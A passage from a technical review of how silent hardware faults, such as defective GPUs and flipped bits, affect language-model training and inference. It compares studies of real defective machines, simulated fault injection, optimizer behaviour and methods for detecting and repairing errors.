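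Errors build up, which complicates the comparison. After one wrong value, every later value on the defective machine may differ from its healthy counterpart, even if the chip makes no further mistakes. To separate new errors from inherited ones, Ma and colleagues ran the experiment at three levels:

- **Within a layer.** After each attention or feed-forward block (the two main parts of a layer), they replaced the defective machine's results with the healthy machine's. Each block then started from correct inputs, so any mismatch had arisen inside that block.
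- **Within a training step.** They let errors build up during one step, compared the gradients, and then copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one before the next step.
- **Over a whole run.** They corrected nothing, as in ordinary training with an undetected defect.

Error rates within layers varied widely between machines. Three of the 15 made no errors. On the worst machine, 2.9 percent of the attention blocks' output values were wrong. Among the machines that did make errors, the least affected had them only in the gradient calculation for feed-forward blocks, at a rate of about one value in 135 trillion. Errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work.

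On several machines, the average wrong value at the worst moment was off by more than 100 times the size of the correct value, and on one machine by trillions of times. Relative errors can be this large when the correct value is close to zero, so the most extreme figures don't necessarily mean that the chip produced enormous numbers.

The effect on a training step was much smaller. If *g* is the list of correct gradients for all the weights and *g′* is the list from the defective machine, the team's measure of noise was

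‖*g′* − *g*‖ / ‖*g*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow in space (the square root of the sum of their squares). For each machine they reported the worst step. The highest figure was 5.1 percent, and the middle one of the 15 was 0.8 percent.

The 5.1 percent figure measures the total noise in the gradient but not how it was distributed, so some weights could have received very inaccurate gradients. The model had about 8 billion weights. If the correct gradients were all of similar size and the whole error fell on a single weight, that weight's gradient would be off by about 4,600 times its normal size.

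When errors were left uncorrected, the pretraining loss on each of the 15 defective machines stayed nearly identical to that of its healthy partner, but the weights moved steadily further from those of the healthy run. On one machine, the weights exactly matched the healthy run's for the first 450 steps and then diverged quickly, presumably after the first error.

The weights separated at about the same speed on most of the machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the defect mainly triggers the separation. One small disturbance puts training on a slightly different path, and normal training then moves the two models apart. The distance between the weights therefore does not measure how much damage the chip did.

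Ma and colleagues also say the models were heading for different optima, or sets of weights at which training would settle. The runs were too short to confirm this. They stopped after 2,500 steps of a schedule designed for 100,000, only 500 steps after the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) reached its full value.

The measurements may also understate how often the defects cause errors. One machine rarely made errors when the team corrected it after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team corrected only the weights. Correcting every block involved constant copying, which kept the accelerators less busy, and Ma and colleagues think the lighter load reduced the errors. Zheng and colleagues also found that two of their defective GPUs made fewer errors after they added heavy monitoring.

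Whether a machine made errors also depended on the type of work. Two of the machines that made no errors in the block-by-block test corrupted gradients in the step-by-step test. Both then completed all the fine-tuning described below without changing any answers.

### Fine-tuned models and the changed seed

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on six sets of questions with fixed answer choices. They trained a separate model for each set on each of the 15 defective machines, 90 models in all. They counted how often each model answered a test question differently from the model fine-tuned on healthy hardware.

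Any change to training alters some answers, so for comparison the team fine-tuned another model on healthy hardware with a different random seed, which changed the order of the training examples. Developers choose a seed arbitrarily in every training run. The table leaves out two failed models, discussed below.

| Question set | Accuracy, healthy machine | Answers changed by a different seed | Most answers changed by a defective machine |
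|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 37.2% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 84.2% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| OpenbookQA (science with given facts) | 83.8% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 90.1% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE (reading exams) | 87.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

In five of the six sets, every defective machine in the table changed fewer answers than the new seed did. In the sixth, ScienceQA, six machines changed more. In 28 of the 90 cases, the defective machine changed no answers. Ma and colleagues describe the effect of the defects as comparable to that of a different seed, which is fair overall, but they compared the defects with only one alternative seed, and another might have changed more answers or fewer.

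Accuracy also stayed close to normal. On CosmosQA, for example, it ranged from 89.7 to 90.8 percent, excluding the failed model. The changed answers were therefore a mixture of new mistakes and new correct answers.

This comparison measures only how many answers changed. A different seed and a defective chip could each change 6 percent of a model's answers but affect entirely different questions. The result makes it less likely that defects usually cause large changes, but it doesn't rule out small changes of an unusual kind.

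The two failed models scored zero. Both were fine-tuned on the same machine, one on CosmosQA and the other on RACE. That machine's models for the other four datasets were normal. In the failed CosmosQA run, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the model had no time to recover. Two other machines had similar spikes in the middle of their CosmosQA runs, but their final models performed normally.

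A score of zero is worse than guessing, since random guesses would get some answers right. The two models had most likely stopped producing usable answers, although Ma and colleagues don't show the models' output. Anyone who ran a basic test would have noticed the failure immediately.

### When training is already unstable

Amazon researchers, including three from the original team, later studied which kinds of training are most vulnerable, using 12 defective machines and the same method of comparing identical runs. Their standard model had about 1.5 billion weights, judging by its dimensions, and they trained it for 5,000 steps.

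They made training less stable in two ways, by raising the learning rate and by raising a setting called β₂. A higher β₂ makes the optimizer average over a longer history when it estimates the typical size of each weight's gradients. They counted a defective machine as clearly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5 percent above the healthy machine's.

| Learning rate | β₂ | Worst result on a defective machine | Machines clearly worse |
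|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | loss 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | loss 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | training diverged | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | loss 0.27% higher | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | loss 3.08% higher | 6 |

In stable training, the defects made almost no difference to the final loss. At the highest learning rate and the highest β₂, about half of the machines ended with a clearly worse loss.

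Early training seemed especially vulnerable. When the researchers trained with the highest learning rate on a healthy machine for the first 2,000 steps and then switched to the defective machines, none of them ended up clearly worse. But in a second test, with a learning rate of 0.002 and a β₂ of 0.99, they switched after 3,000 steps. Five defective machines still finished clearly worse, even though the healthy machine had no significant loss spikes over the same period.

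The width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token inside the network, could also determine whether a defect appeared at all. One machine made no errors at a width of 1,024 but did at 2,048. Another ran the standard model, with a width of 2,304, without errors, but at a width of 6,144 it produced sudden, very large gradients and then NaN results. Skipping the steps that contained NaN did not save the run, which diverged after about 1,500 steps. On most of the machines, though, the wider models finished with nearly the same loss as on healthy hardware. The widest model also had half as many layers as the standard one, so the test is better evidence about the effect of width than about the effect of total size.

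The researchers then tried capping individual gradients, in case a few extreme values were causing most of the harm. The most effective type of cap adjusted to each weight's recent gradients. It prevented the divergence at the highest learning rate, and in the test that switched machines after 3,000 steps, its strictest version cut the largest loss gap from 1.21 percent to 0.07 percent. These results fit the idea that a small total error can do damage when it is concentrated in a few weights. No cap prevented the NaN results, and most versions slightly worsened training on the healthy machine.

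An important weakness of the design is that the researchers compared the defective machines with only one healthy run per setting and did not repeat that run with other seeds. At the highest learning rate, training was unstable even on healthy hardware, so a different seed might have caused the same spikes, or even a divergence, without any defect. The experiment shows that training can go badly when defects are combined with unstable settings, but it can't separate the specific effect of a defect from the effect of any small disturbance. The researchers also measured only the training loss, not how the models would have answered questions.

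### From single machines to deployed models

In each of the Amazon experiments, one defective machine trained a model by itself. In a large training job, it would be one of many. If 1,000 machines contributed equally to each update, averaging would reduce the noise from one of them to roughly a thousandth of its original size. For most of the defects that Ma and colleagues measured, very little noise would remain.

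Averaging doesn't help much against extreme values. When a thousand values are averaged, a single infinite one makes the result infinite, and an error of a trillion still shifts it by a billion. Lei and colleagues describe an incident in a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs in which silent corruption caused clear spikes in the gradients and the loss. Training returned to normal after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed the job.

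The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and the runs were short. The follow-up gives some reason to think that wider models expose more defects, but nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as those that leading companies train.

The only finished models that Ma and colleagues tested were fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers. They did not test whether a model told the truth about its own work, refused harmful requests or followed instructions while using tools, and they did not run the later stages of training that teach these behaviors. A model could change in any of these respects and still keep its accuracy on reading exams. Tyagi and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the cumulative effect of such defects on a model's final behavior was still largely unexplored.

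Testing this would need the same kind of control that Ma and colleagues used for question answering. Models trained with different seeds may also differ in how often they refuse a request or misreport a result. If a model trained on a defective machine behaved differently, a researcher could not tell whether the defect was responsible without knowing how much these rates normally vary between seeds.

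None of these experiments examined the errors that a defective GPU makes while a finished model is answering users. The nearest example on real hardware is a radiation test of a much smaller system. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), a chip classified images while in a proton beam. In one batch, it labeled the first 61 images correctly and the remaining 39 "bird," although none of the test images showed a bird.

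The program ran at its usual speed and reported no error, and the system log was empty. Radiation rather than a defect caused the fault, but its effect persisted because the corrupted part of the system was not refreshed between images. The program therefore repeated a consistent wrong answer rather than producing random noise.

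## Simulated faults during training

Ma and colleagues used defective machines, so they could not choose where in the model errors fell, when they occurred or how large they were. Researchers can control all three by simulating faults. In a fault injection experiment, they train a model on healthy hardware and deliberately change chosen numbers along the way. For example, they can corrupt the same bit of the same calculation in every tenth step, repeat the run with the error somewhere else, and compare both runs with an otherwise identical one without errors. However, they also have to decide what a fault looks like, and a poor choice can make training seem more or less resistant to faults than it is.

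An early large study of this kind was *Understanding and Mitigating Hardware Failures in Deep Learning Training Systems* (2023), by He and colleagues. They ran more than 2.9 million experiments, mostly on image-recognition networks. Depending on the network, 82 to 90 percent of the faults made no significant difference to the final accuracy. Some of the others produced infinities or NaNs almost immediately. The rest lowered accuracy for thousands of steps without any error message. Later studies examined language models.

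### Flipped bits in matrix multiplications

At the Technical University of Berlin, Altenbernd and colleagues trained models built like Meta's LLaMA, with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, on a single GPU. They corrupted only one type of GPU instruction, which multiplies small blocks of sixteen-bit numbers and adds up the products. Just before the instruction ran, their software flipped a bit in one of its inputs, and just afterward it restored the original value, so only the result of the calculation was wrong.

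Their first test used the smallest model and lasted 1,000 steps, with faults in about one step out of ten. They tried every bit of the input in turn:

| Bit flipped | Effect on the number | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Any fraction bit, or the sign bit | changes it by at most half, or reverses its sign | none measurable |
| Three lowest exponent bits | multiplies or divides it by 2, 4 or 16 | none measurable |
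| Next two exponent bits | multiplies or divides it by 256 or 65,536 | higher loss |
| Three highest exponent bits | multiplies or divides it by 2^32 or more | NaN |

The next test compared different parts of the training step. Each step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and a backward pass, which uses the error in those predictions to compute the gradients. The team corrupted 15 matrix multiplications one at a time, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass.

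Most faults in the forward pass had no lasting effect on the loss. Flipping the highest exponent bit produced NaNs in almost every multiplication, but the final loss rose almost exclusively when the fault was in the backward pass. A few forward faults caused small loss spikes that disappeared immediately. In one multiplication, probably the one that computes attention scores, faults briefly pushed those scores as high as 3 × 10^20.

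Backward faults did more harm. The overall length of the gradient (‖*g*‖, as in the Amazon experiments) was normally about 2. Some backward faults raised it to between 100 and 10^19, and a few made it infinite. In every run, including those with a normal loss, the final weights differed from those of the fault-free run.

The effect depended heavily on how often a fault occurred. For one damaging fault, the loss after 1,000 steps was 7.38 when the fault occurred in every step, 4.77 when it occurred in one step in ten, and 4.33 when it occurred in one in a hundred. When it occurred in one in a thousand, the loss was 4.30, the same as without faults. A fault that began at step 500 and lasted nine steps raised the final loss to 4.35, while one that lasted a single step left it at 4.30.

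### How an error fades or lingers

Normalization, gradient clipping and the optimizer's running averages all affect how long an error lasts, although engineers introduced them for other reasons.

Normalization keeps the numbers that represent each token at a steady overall size. Suppose a token has 2,048 of these numbers and an error makes one enormous. A common form of normalization divides every number by the root mean square of the set. The enormous number becomes about 45 (the square root of 2,048), and the others become almost zero. The error can no longer overflow the next calculation, but the network has lost most of what it had computed about that token. This damage is temporary because the next training step computes new activations.

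He and colleagues found that normalization can also prolong an error. Batch normalization, common in image networks, keeps a running average across training steps and uses it only when the model is tested or deployed. A huge value in that average could lower test accuracy while training accuracy stayed normal. Most language models use forms of normalization that keep no such average.

Gradient clipping limits the overall length of the gradient. If ‖*g*‖ exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies every gradient by τ/‖*g*‖. This prevents one enormous gradient from causing an enormous update, but it shrinks all the correct gradients to almost nothing, so the model learns very little from that step. The corrupted gradient also remains far too large, at about 7,700 times its normal value in a model with 60 million weights whose gradients are normally similar in size.

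The Berlin team's optimizer, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each weight:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

Apart from some small corrections, the optimizer changes the weight by η*m*/√*v*, where η is the learning rate and *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient and its square. If one corrupted gradient *g* dominates both averages, *m* is about (1 − β₁)*g* and √*v* is about √(1 − β₂) × *g*. The *g* cancels, so with the Berlin settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate, however large the error was.

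The same averages also preserve the error. The corrupted *m* keeps pushing the weight in the wrong direction for about ten or twenty steps. The inflated *v* lasts much longer, and until it shrinks, the optimizer divides correct gradients by too large a number, so the weight barely changes. For the gradient that was 7,700 times too large, √*v* would take about 11,000 steps to return to its normal size with β₂ = 0.999, but only about 290 with β₂ = 0.95. This may help explain why the Amazon researchers' defective machines did more harm at the higher setting.

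Very large errors can defeat these safeguards. If ‖*g*‖ is infinite, τ/‖*g*‖ is zero, and clipping erases every gradient. The norm can be infinite even when each gradient is finite, because computing it requires squaring the gradients, and the square of a number such as 10^20 is too large for a 32-bit format. The optimizer then moves all the weights using only its old averages. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, one faulty GPU could waste the work of thousands, though they tested only one GPU. When they turned clipping off, *v* became infinite. An infinite average never decays, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled.

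### Attention errors and gradient exponents

Attention uses a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares one token's query with another's key to score how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

Researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei corrupted each of these calculations separately in two small language models for *TrainSDC*. They recorded the largest jump in the loss and the difference that remained at the end. Errors in the values caused large jumps that mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end.

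The first effect is small because softmax keeps each score's share between 0 and 1, however wrong the score is, so the output is still an average of ordinary values. But the token may now draw on the wrong parts of the text. Gradients computed from this mistake look normal, but they still change the weights. The team's measurements confirmed that query and key errors shrink as they pass through the network. They did not directly show that misdirected attention causes the lasting difference, although that is a reasonable explanation.

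Very different thresholds may explain why these results seem to conflict with the Berlin finding that forward faults are mostly harmless. In the Berlin study, the final loss of fault-free runs varied by about 0.006 between random seeds. *TrainSDC* compared repeated runs from the same checkpoint, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005. A lasting effect could easily exceed the *TrainSDC* threshold and still be too small to notice in the Berlin study.

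In the backward pass, the location of the error mattered much less, and the exponent of the corrupted gradient mattered most. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the gradient, which can then dominate the update, while a flip from 1 to 0 only removes that gradient's contribution. Very small gradients have more zeros among their important exponent bits, so flips are more likely to enlarge them.

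A gradient of 2^(−20), about one millionth, has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth bit from the left multiplies it by 65,536. If the software first multiplies the gradient by 2^15, the exponent bits become 01111010, and the same flip divides the number by 65,536. To use this as a defense, the team multiplied the loss by 2^15 before the backward pass, which scales every gradient by the same amount, and divided the gradients by 2^15 before clipping. On healthy hardware, the scaling leaves the update unchanged.

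They tested the idea on larger models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, trained from random weights. For nine scaling factors, they compared the damage predicted from the exponents with the measured damage. The two rankings agreed well for Qwen (correlation 0.87) but less clearly for Llama (0.65, which could be chance). Scaling also can't remove the largest danger, a flip of the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1, because that bit is 0 in any gradient smaller than 2.

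### Repairing damage by repeating a step

Errors that disturb the size of the updates can be caught while training is still running. Altenbernd and colleagues monitored the updates for sudden jumps, giving more weight to a jump if the gradient had also grown. When they saw one, they discarded the step and computed it again. They tested this with faults chosen to be especially damaging, which occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted up to five steps each. After 10,000 steps, the losses were:

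| Model size | No faults | Faults, no repair | Faults, steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Repeating the suspicious steps restored the normal loss, and monitoring slowed training by about 1 percent. Without repair, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average.

The team switched the fault off during each repeat, so the second attempt was always correct. A real defect could cause the same error twice. The team expects the GPU would usually schedule the work differently the second time and give a different result, but they did not test this.

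The Berlin method did less well in the *TrainSDC* comparison. With ten corrupted values per fault, the Llama model's final loss was 0.017 above normal without protection and 0.011 above normal with the Berlin method, which also slowed training by 12 percent. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training failed completely, while the Berlin method kept the final loss within about 0.005 of normal. The method looks for large jumps, so it works better on large errors. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who may not have used the best version of the Berlin detector.

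Their own system computes all queries and keys twice, checks for abnormal activations and scales the gradients. In these tests, they also repeated each flagged step without the fault. The system kept the final loss within 0.001 of normal in every test and slowed training by 1.7 percent on Llama and 6.8 percent on Qwen. In the forward pass, it detected fewer than half of the ten-value faults. Since the final loss was almost normal, most of the faults it missed probably did little lasting harm.

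### Does training heal itself?

Meta says that training can absorb only a limited subset of silent errors, although it is often thought to repair hardware errors by itself because each step adjusts the weights again. Meta argues that "in most realistic scenarios, self-resilience is inadequate" because real faults persist from step to step and the compact number formats used in AI put more information into each bit. It published no measurements to support the statement.

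Tyagi and colleagues tested the effects of lasting hardware defects by training two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million weights, 7,664 times in all. They first simulated broken circuits in the actual design of NVIDIA's H100, then reproduced the error patterns while training on real H100s. They judged each model by its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity without faults was 28.54.

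Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of runs ended within 1 percent of that score. Defects that acted in at most 1 of every 100 steps had no detectable effect on the score, but those that acted in at least 1 of every 20 sometimes did. Even when a defect acted in every step, the median score in one sixteen-bit format was 28.58. But the worst 5 percent of those scores were 192 or higher, from runs that had settled on a poor model without collapsing.

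The 57 to 76 percent figure depends on how the team divided its runs between rare and frequent faults, so it is not the chance that a real defect is harmless.

In some runs, the loss looked normal even though the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Models from these runs, and from runs that had recovered after loss spikes, scored lower than fault-free models on two language tests. Changing the random seed can also shift test scores, so a small drop is weak evidence of damage.

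With the smaller model, runs in an eight-bit format crashed more often than runs in the sixteen-bit format float16 (42 percent compared with 17 percent), but fewer of them finished with a changed perplexity (0.5 percent compared with 11 percent). Meta's warning about compact formats is therefore consistent with the crash rates but not with the rates of silent damage.

In a more troubling case, Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues (2025), in *ML Accelerator Reliability*, trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on a simulated accelerator in which one bit of certain weights was stuck at 0. Training accuracy, measured with the fault present, looked normal, but accuracy on new images, measured without the fault, kept falling until the model was nearly useless.

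Their theory is that the model had adapted to the broken chip. If the weights were standard 32-bit numbers, the stuck bit was high in the exponent, and forcing it to 0 would shrink most of the affected weights to almost zero. The rest of the network could learn to work without them, and on a healthy chip they would suddenly have an effect again. This is one example with a small network, and the team was still investigating when the effect occurs. In a large cluster, most machines would be healthy, so there would be much less pressure on the model to adapt to a single bad one.

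Whether training recovers from faults depends partly on what counts as recovery. The loss often returns to normal, especially after rare or small errors. On real hardware, Ma and colleagues also found that the loss stayed close to normal during pretraining on all 15 defective machines. Meta's phrase "most realistic scenarios" therefore looks too strong if it refers to the loss in stable training. But the weights don't return to their original path, and frequent faults can prevent recovery. The lasting query and key errors, and the steps lost to each fault in Berlin, also support Meta's view that later training doesn't undo everything.

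### How realistic the simulated faults are

Altenbernd and colleagues describe their experiments as stress tests, because they injected faults far more often than companies have reported them occurring. Google confirmed corruption in about 1 in 6,700 steps of the Gemini 2.5 run, well below the rates that did visible harm in Berlin or in the GPT-2 runs. However, a low average rate can still include bursts of errors. The worst of ByteDance's defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time engineers repeated the work that had exposed the defect.

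The simulated errors also differ in form from those a broken circuit produces. In their simulation of a data-center GPU, Tung and colleagues found that only about 1 percent of wrong values were infinities or NaNs. Wrong values tended to appear at regular intervals in the output. A fault in the circuits that schedule work often corrupted 20 to 75 percent of a processing unit's results.

*TrainSDC*, by contrast, flipped four random bits in each chosen value. In a bfloat16 number, this changes at least one exponent bit 96 percent of the time, and the highest exponent bit 25 percent of the time. Its experiments therefore contain far more extreme errors than a typical defect would cause. The circuit simulation covered only points stuck at 0 or 1, not slow signals, and some of its many zeros appeared because the output memory initially contained zeros. During real training, that memory might hold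 old results instead.

Tyagi and colleagues simulated real defects most closely, but they favored single-bit flips, which were the minority in Tung's simulation. They also chose the timing and the affected layer at random. Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, while data-dependent ones, like those on ByteDance's GPUs, may repeatedly go in the same direction and build up. The stuck bit studied by Deutsch and colleagues did cause data-dependent errors, since it changed only values in which that bit should have been 1.

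Some conclusions hold despite these differences. A large error is more dangerous than a small one, whatever its cause, because of how the number formats and the optimizer work. Weights can drift while the loss looks normal, as Ma and colleagues observed on defective machines. Occasional errors rarely affect the loss when training is stable.

The percentages of harmless faults and the rankings of the most vulnerable calculations don't carry over to real hardware. The studies also disagree about the ranking. In the Berlin study, the backward pass was more fragile. In the GPT-2 runs, faults in the forward pass did serious harm, while errors injected directly into the weights' gradients did little, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. The Berlin team had only one GPU, so its gradient errors weren't diluted.

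## Simulated faults while a model answers

When training ends, the weights stop changing, so no later updates can repair a fault or build on it. A fault then matters for its effect on the text a user reads, or on the actions the model takes if it works as an agent. Researchers measure this effect by injecting random bit flips into a finished model.

### From a wrong number to a wrong answer

Suppose a chip returns one wrong activation while a model is solving a word problem. Normalization may shrink the error, and later layers may dilute it. Whatever is left changes the token scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible, with scores *a* and *b*, the first has a probability of

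1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Suppose a plus sign scores 5.0 and a minus sign 4.6, which gives the plus sign a probability of about 60 percent. An error that lowers the plus sign's score by 0.3 cuts its probability to about 52 percent, so greedy decoding still writes a plus sign. An error that lowers the score by 0.5 cuts the probability to about 48 percent, so greedy decoding writes a minus sign instead. The model then generates every later token from text that contains the minus sign.

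*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign in the second step of a solution, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. In some of the paper's tests, beam search reduced the harm from such faults. It keeps several possible continuations and chooses the one with the highest overall probability, so it can drop a continuation that contains an unlikely token.

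The team injected more than 13 million faults, mainly into models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Some faults flipped one or two bits in an activation. Others flipped two bits in a weight, because ECC would repair a single flipped bit in memory. On average, a fault lowered a model's score by 2.3 percent of its normal value.

Weight faults did more harm than activation faults because they spread further. When a layer multiplies its input by its weights, each row of the result belongs to one token. A wrong activation affects a single row at first, and in the example that Sun and colleagues traced, the next normalization step absorbed it. A wrong weight corrupts a whole column, or one number for every token, and the next layer spreads the error to all the other columns. The wrong weight also stays in place for the rest of the answer.

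The difference was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Weight faults cut accuracy by 13.1 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and by 9.4 percent on Falcon3-7B. The average drop over all three types of fault was only 3.9 percent, which implies that activation faults reduced accuracy by about 0.2 percent.

### Faults in the prompt and in the answer

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues built a tool called LLMFI that flips a bit at a chosen stage of the answer. They used it on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek's 7B chat model and Google's Gemma 7B, which have between 3.8 and 8.5 billion weights. The 13 tasks were seven sets of multiple-choice questions in English, two multilingual sets, two of mathematics and two of programming. The team ran ten trials per question, flipping one bit in a random place each time.

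The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the tasks, averaged over the three models. In each pair, the first number is for activation faults and the second for weight faults.

| Task | No fault | Fault while reading the prompt | Fault at the first token | Fault at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.7 | 82.8 / 82.1 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 83.7 / 83.7 |
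| ARC (school science) | 76.3 | 75.7 / 74.9 | 73.4 / 75.8 | 76.2 / 76.3 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 61.2 | 60.4 / 59.3 | 60.0 / 59.0 | 60.5 / 60.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.4 | 40.2 / 38.2 | 38.5 / 37.4 | 42.0 / 41.9 |

On BoolQ and ARC, the first token is the answer, so activation faults did the most harm when they occurred during that token, and faults at later tokens did almost none. On the mathematics and programming tasks, weight faults did more harm than activation faults because they affected every token that followed. The largest average loss on any task was 5.0 points, on HumanEval.

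Faults at later tokens may look milder than they are. The team chose each fault's position at random within the maximum length allowed, so in a short answer the fault could land after the useful part had ended.

A fault that occurs while the model reads the prompt affects the output mainly through the stored keys and values (the KV cache). In one test, Huang and colleagues generated the first token a second time from the same cache and compared the two tokens. The comparison caught 82 percent of the activation faults that had lowered accuracy. Most of the others had corrupted the cache, so both attempts gave the same wrong token.

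Flipping bits directly in the cache usually had little effect, lowering ARC scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points. But the effect varied sharply between layers. In Phi, accuracy was 82.5 percent with faults in layer 8 and 73.3 percent with faults in layer 9. The team suspects that some layers store more important context than others, but did not test this.

More context in the prompt seemed to reduce the effect of faults. With ten worked examples before each ARC question instead of none, Phi's accuracy under first-token faults rose from 78.5 to 81.8 percent, while its fault-free accuracy stayed fairly stable.

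All of these percentages are net changes, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

### Why one fault in five looks abnormal

Chai and colleagues report a much higher figure. In their experiments, a single flipped bit caused an abnormal outcome in 21.7 percent of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6 percent. These are averages over six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families (124 million to 3.2 billion weights), with 4,000 runs per model.

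Their method injects faults into parts of the computation that LLMFI does not reach. It picks a random GPU instruction and flips a bit in one of the values that the instruction reads. That value may be part of the model's arithmetic or a memory address. A wrong address often points to memory that the program isn't allowed to use, which crashes the program.

Crashes seem to make up nearly all of the 21.7 percent. In a separate set of single-fault experiments, the team did 3,000 runs on each model and found 200 cases of silent corruption. If 200 is the total for all six models, silent corruption occurred in about 1.1 percent of runs. The approximate breakdown for one fault would then be:

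- **Unchanged output:** 78 percent
- **Crash or other detected failure:** 21 percent
- **Output with at least one different token:** 1 percent

Their tests of individual bit positions support this reading. At most positions, about 1 percent of flips or fewer caused silent corruption. At the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number, the figure reached 24 percent in some models.

Chai and colleagues count any changed token as corruption, so even the 1 percent is not a rate of wrong answers, much less harmful ones. If each of eight independent faults had a 21.7 percent chance of causing an abnormal outcome, at least one would do so in 85.9 percent of runs. The team found almost exactly that, 85.6 percent, so the result does not show that several faults make each other worse.

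In another set of experiments, Chai's team measured how often the model still completed a task correctly. GSM8K held up comparatively well, and some models still answered correctly in about 60 percent of runs after eight faults. Sun and colleagues found GSM8K the most fragile task, but the two studies measured different things. Chai's team used a single question per task, one that the model always answered correctly without faults, and most of the failures they recorded were probably crashes.

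### What the faulty answers look like

Sun and colleagues sorted wrong answers into "distorted", with repeated or meaningless tokens, and "subtly wrong", which read normally but contain incorrect information. On GSM8K, weight faults produced distorted text in 13.3 percent of outputs, and activation faults did so in about 1 percent. These figures probably describe Qwen2.5-7B, since Falcon3-7B produced much less distorted text. Flips in the fraction bits never caused distorted text.

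In most of the tests, subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones. That comparison overstates the effect of the faults, because the team counted every incorrect answer as corrupted, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. Activation faults hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K, so most of the subtly wrong answers in those tests were probably ordinary mistakes. Some clearly came from faults, such as the changed plus sign, but the published figures don't show how many.

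In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits throughout the weights of models that write long chains of reasoning, then tested the models on competition mathematics. They sorted the bad answers into four categories: garbled tokens, mixed languages, faulty logic in normal-looking text, and answers that stop too early. At the lowest error rates, nearly all the bad answers had faulty logic. Mixed languages and early stops appeared at intermediate rates, and garbled text dominated at the highest. In programming tests, faulty logic dominated up to one flipped bit per billion, and above that rate all the bad answers were garbled.

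This pattern also needs careful interpretation at low flip rates. A model with 7 billion sixteen-bit weights has about 112 billion bits. At the lowest rate tested, one flip per trillion bits, about nine trials in ten would have had no flipped bits. Most of the faulty logic at that rate must therefore have come from the models themselves rather than from bit flips. At one flip per billion bits, a trial would have about 112 flips, far more than the single fault in most other studies.

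Huang and colleagues also saw a model mix languages. DeepSeek's model switched from English to Chinese after a single flipped bit, and they point out that these are the two main languages in its training data. Someone who read the output without knowing about the fault could easily look for another explanation.

An answer can also change without becoming worse. In a translation test, Sun and colleagues injected faults into the part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which experts process each token. About 37 percent of runs had at least one changed token, but the translation scores fell by only about 2 percent, so many of the changed translations must have been about as good as the originals.

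Repetition was a particular problem for agents. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) describes "token storms," in which a model repeats a single token until it reaches the length limit.

The studies used different models and faults, so the figures in this table don't add up to 100 percent.

| Output | How often |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 78% of runs with one random fault in a GPU instruction (Chai and colleagues) |
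| Differently worded but still acceptable | no direct count; in the translation test, 37% of runs had a changed token, with little loss of quality (Sun and colleagues) |
| Fluent but wrong | most wrong answers in most of the GSM8K tests, but this includes ordinary mistakes (Sun and colleagues) |
| Repetitive | token storms in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty agent runs, depending on the model (Rubey and colleagues) |
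| Garbled or repetitive, counted together | 13.3% of GSM8K outputs with weight faults, about 1% with activation faults (Sun and colleagues) |

Fluent wrong answers are the hardest to recognize as hardware errors, and they also have the least reliable estimates. A good estimate would require comparing each answer produced under a fault with the same model's fault-free answer to the same question, and counting only the cases where a right answer became a wrong one that still read normally.

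### Does longer reasoning repair errors?

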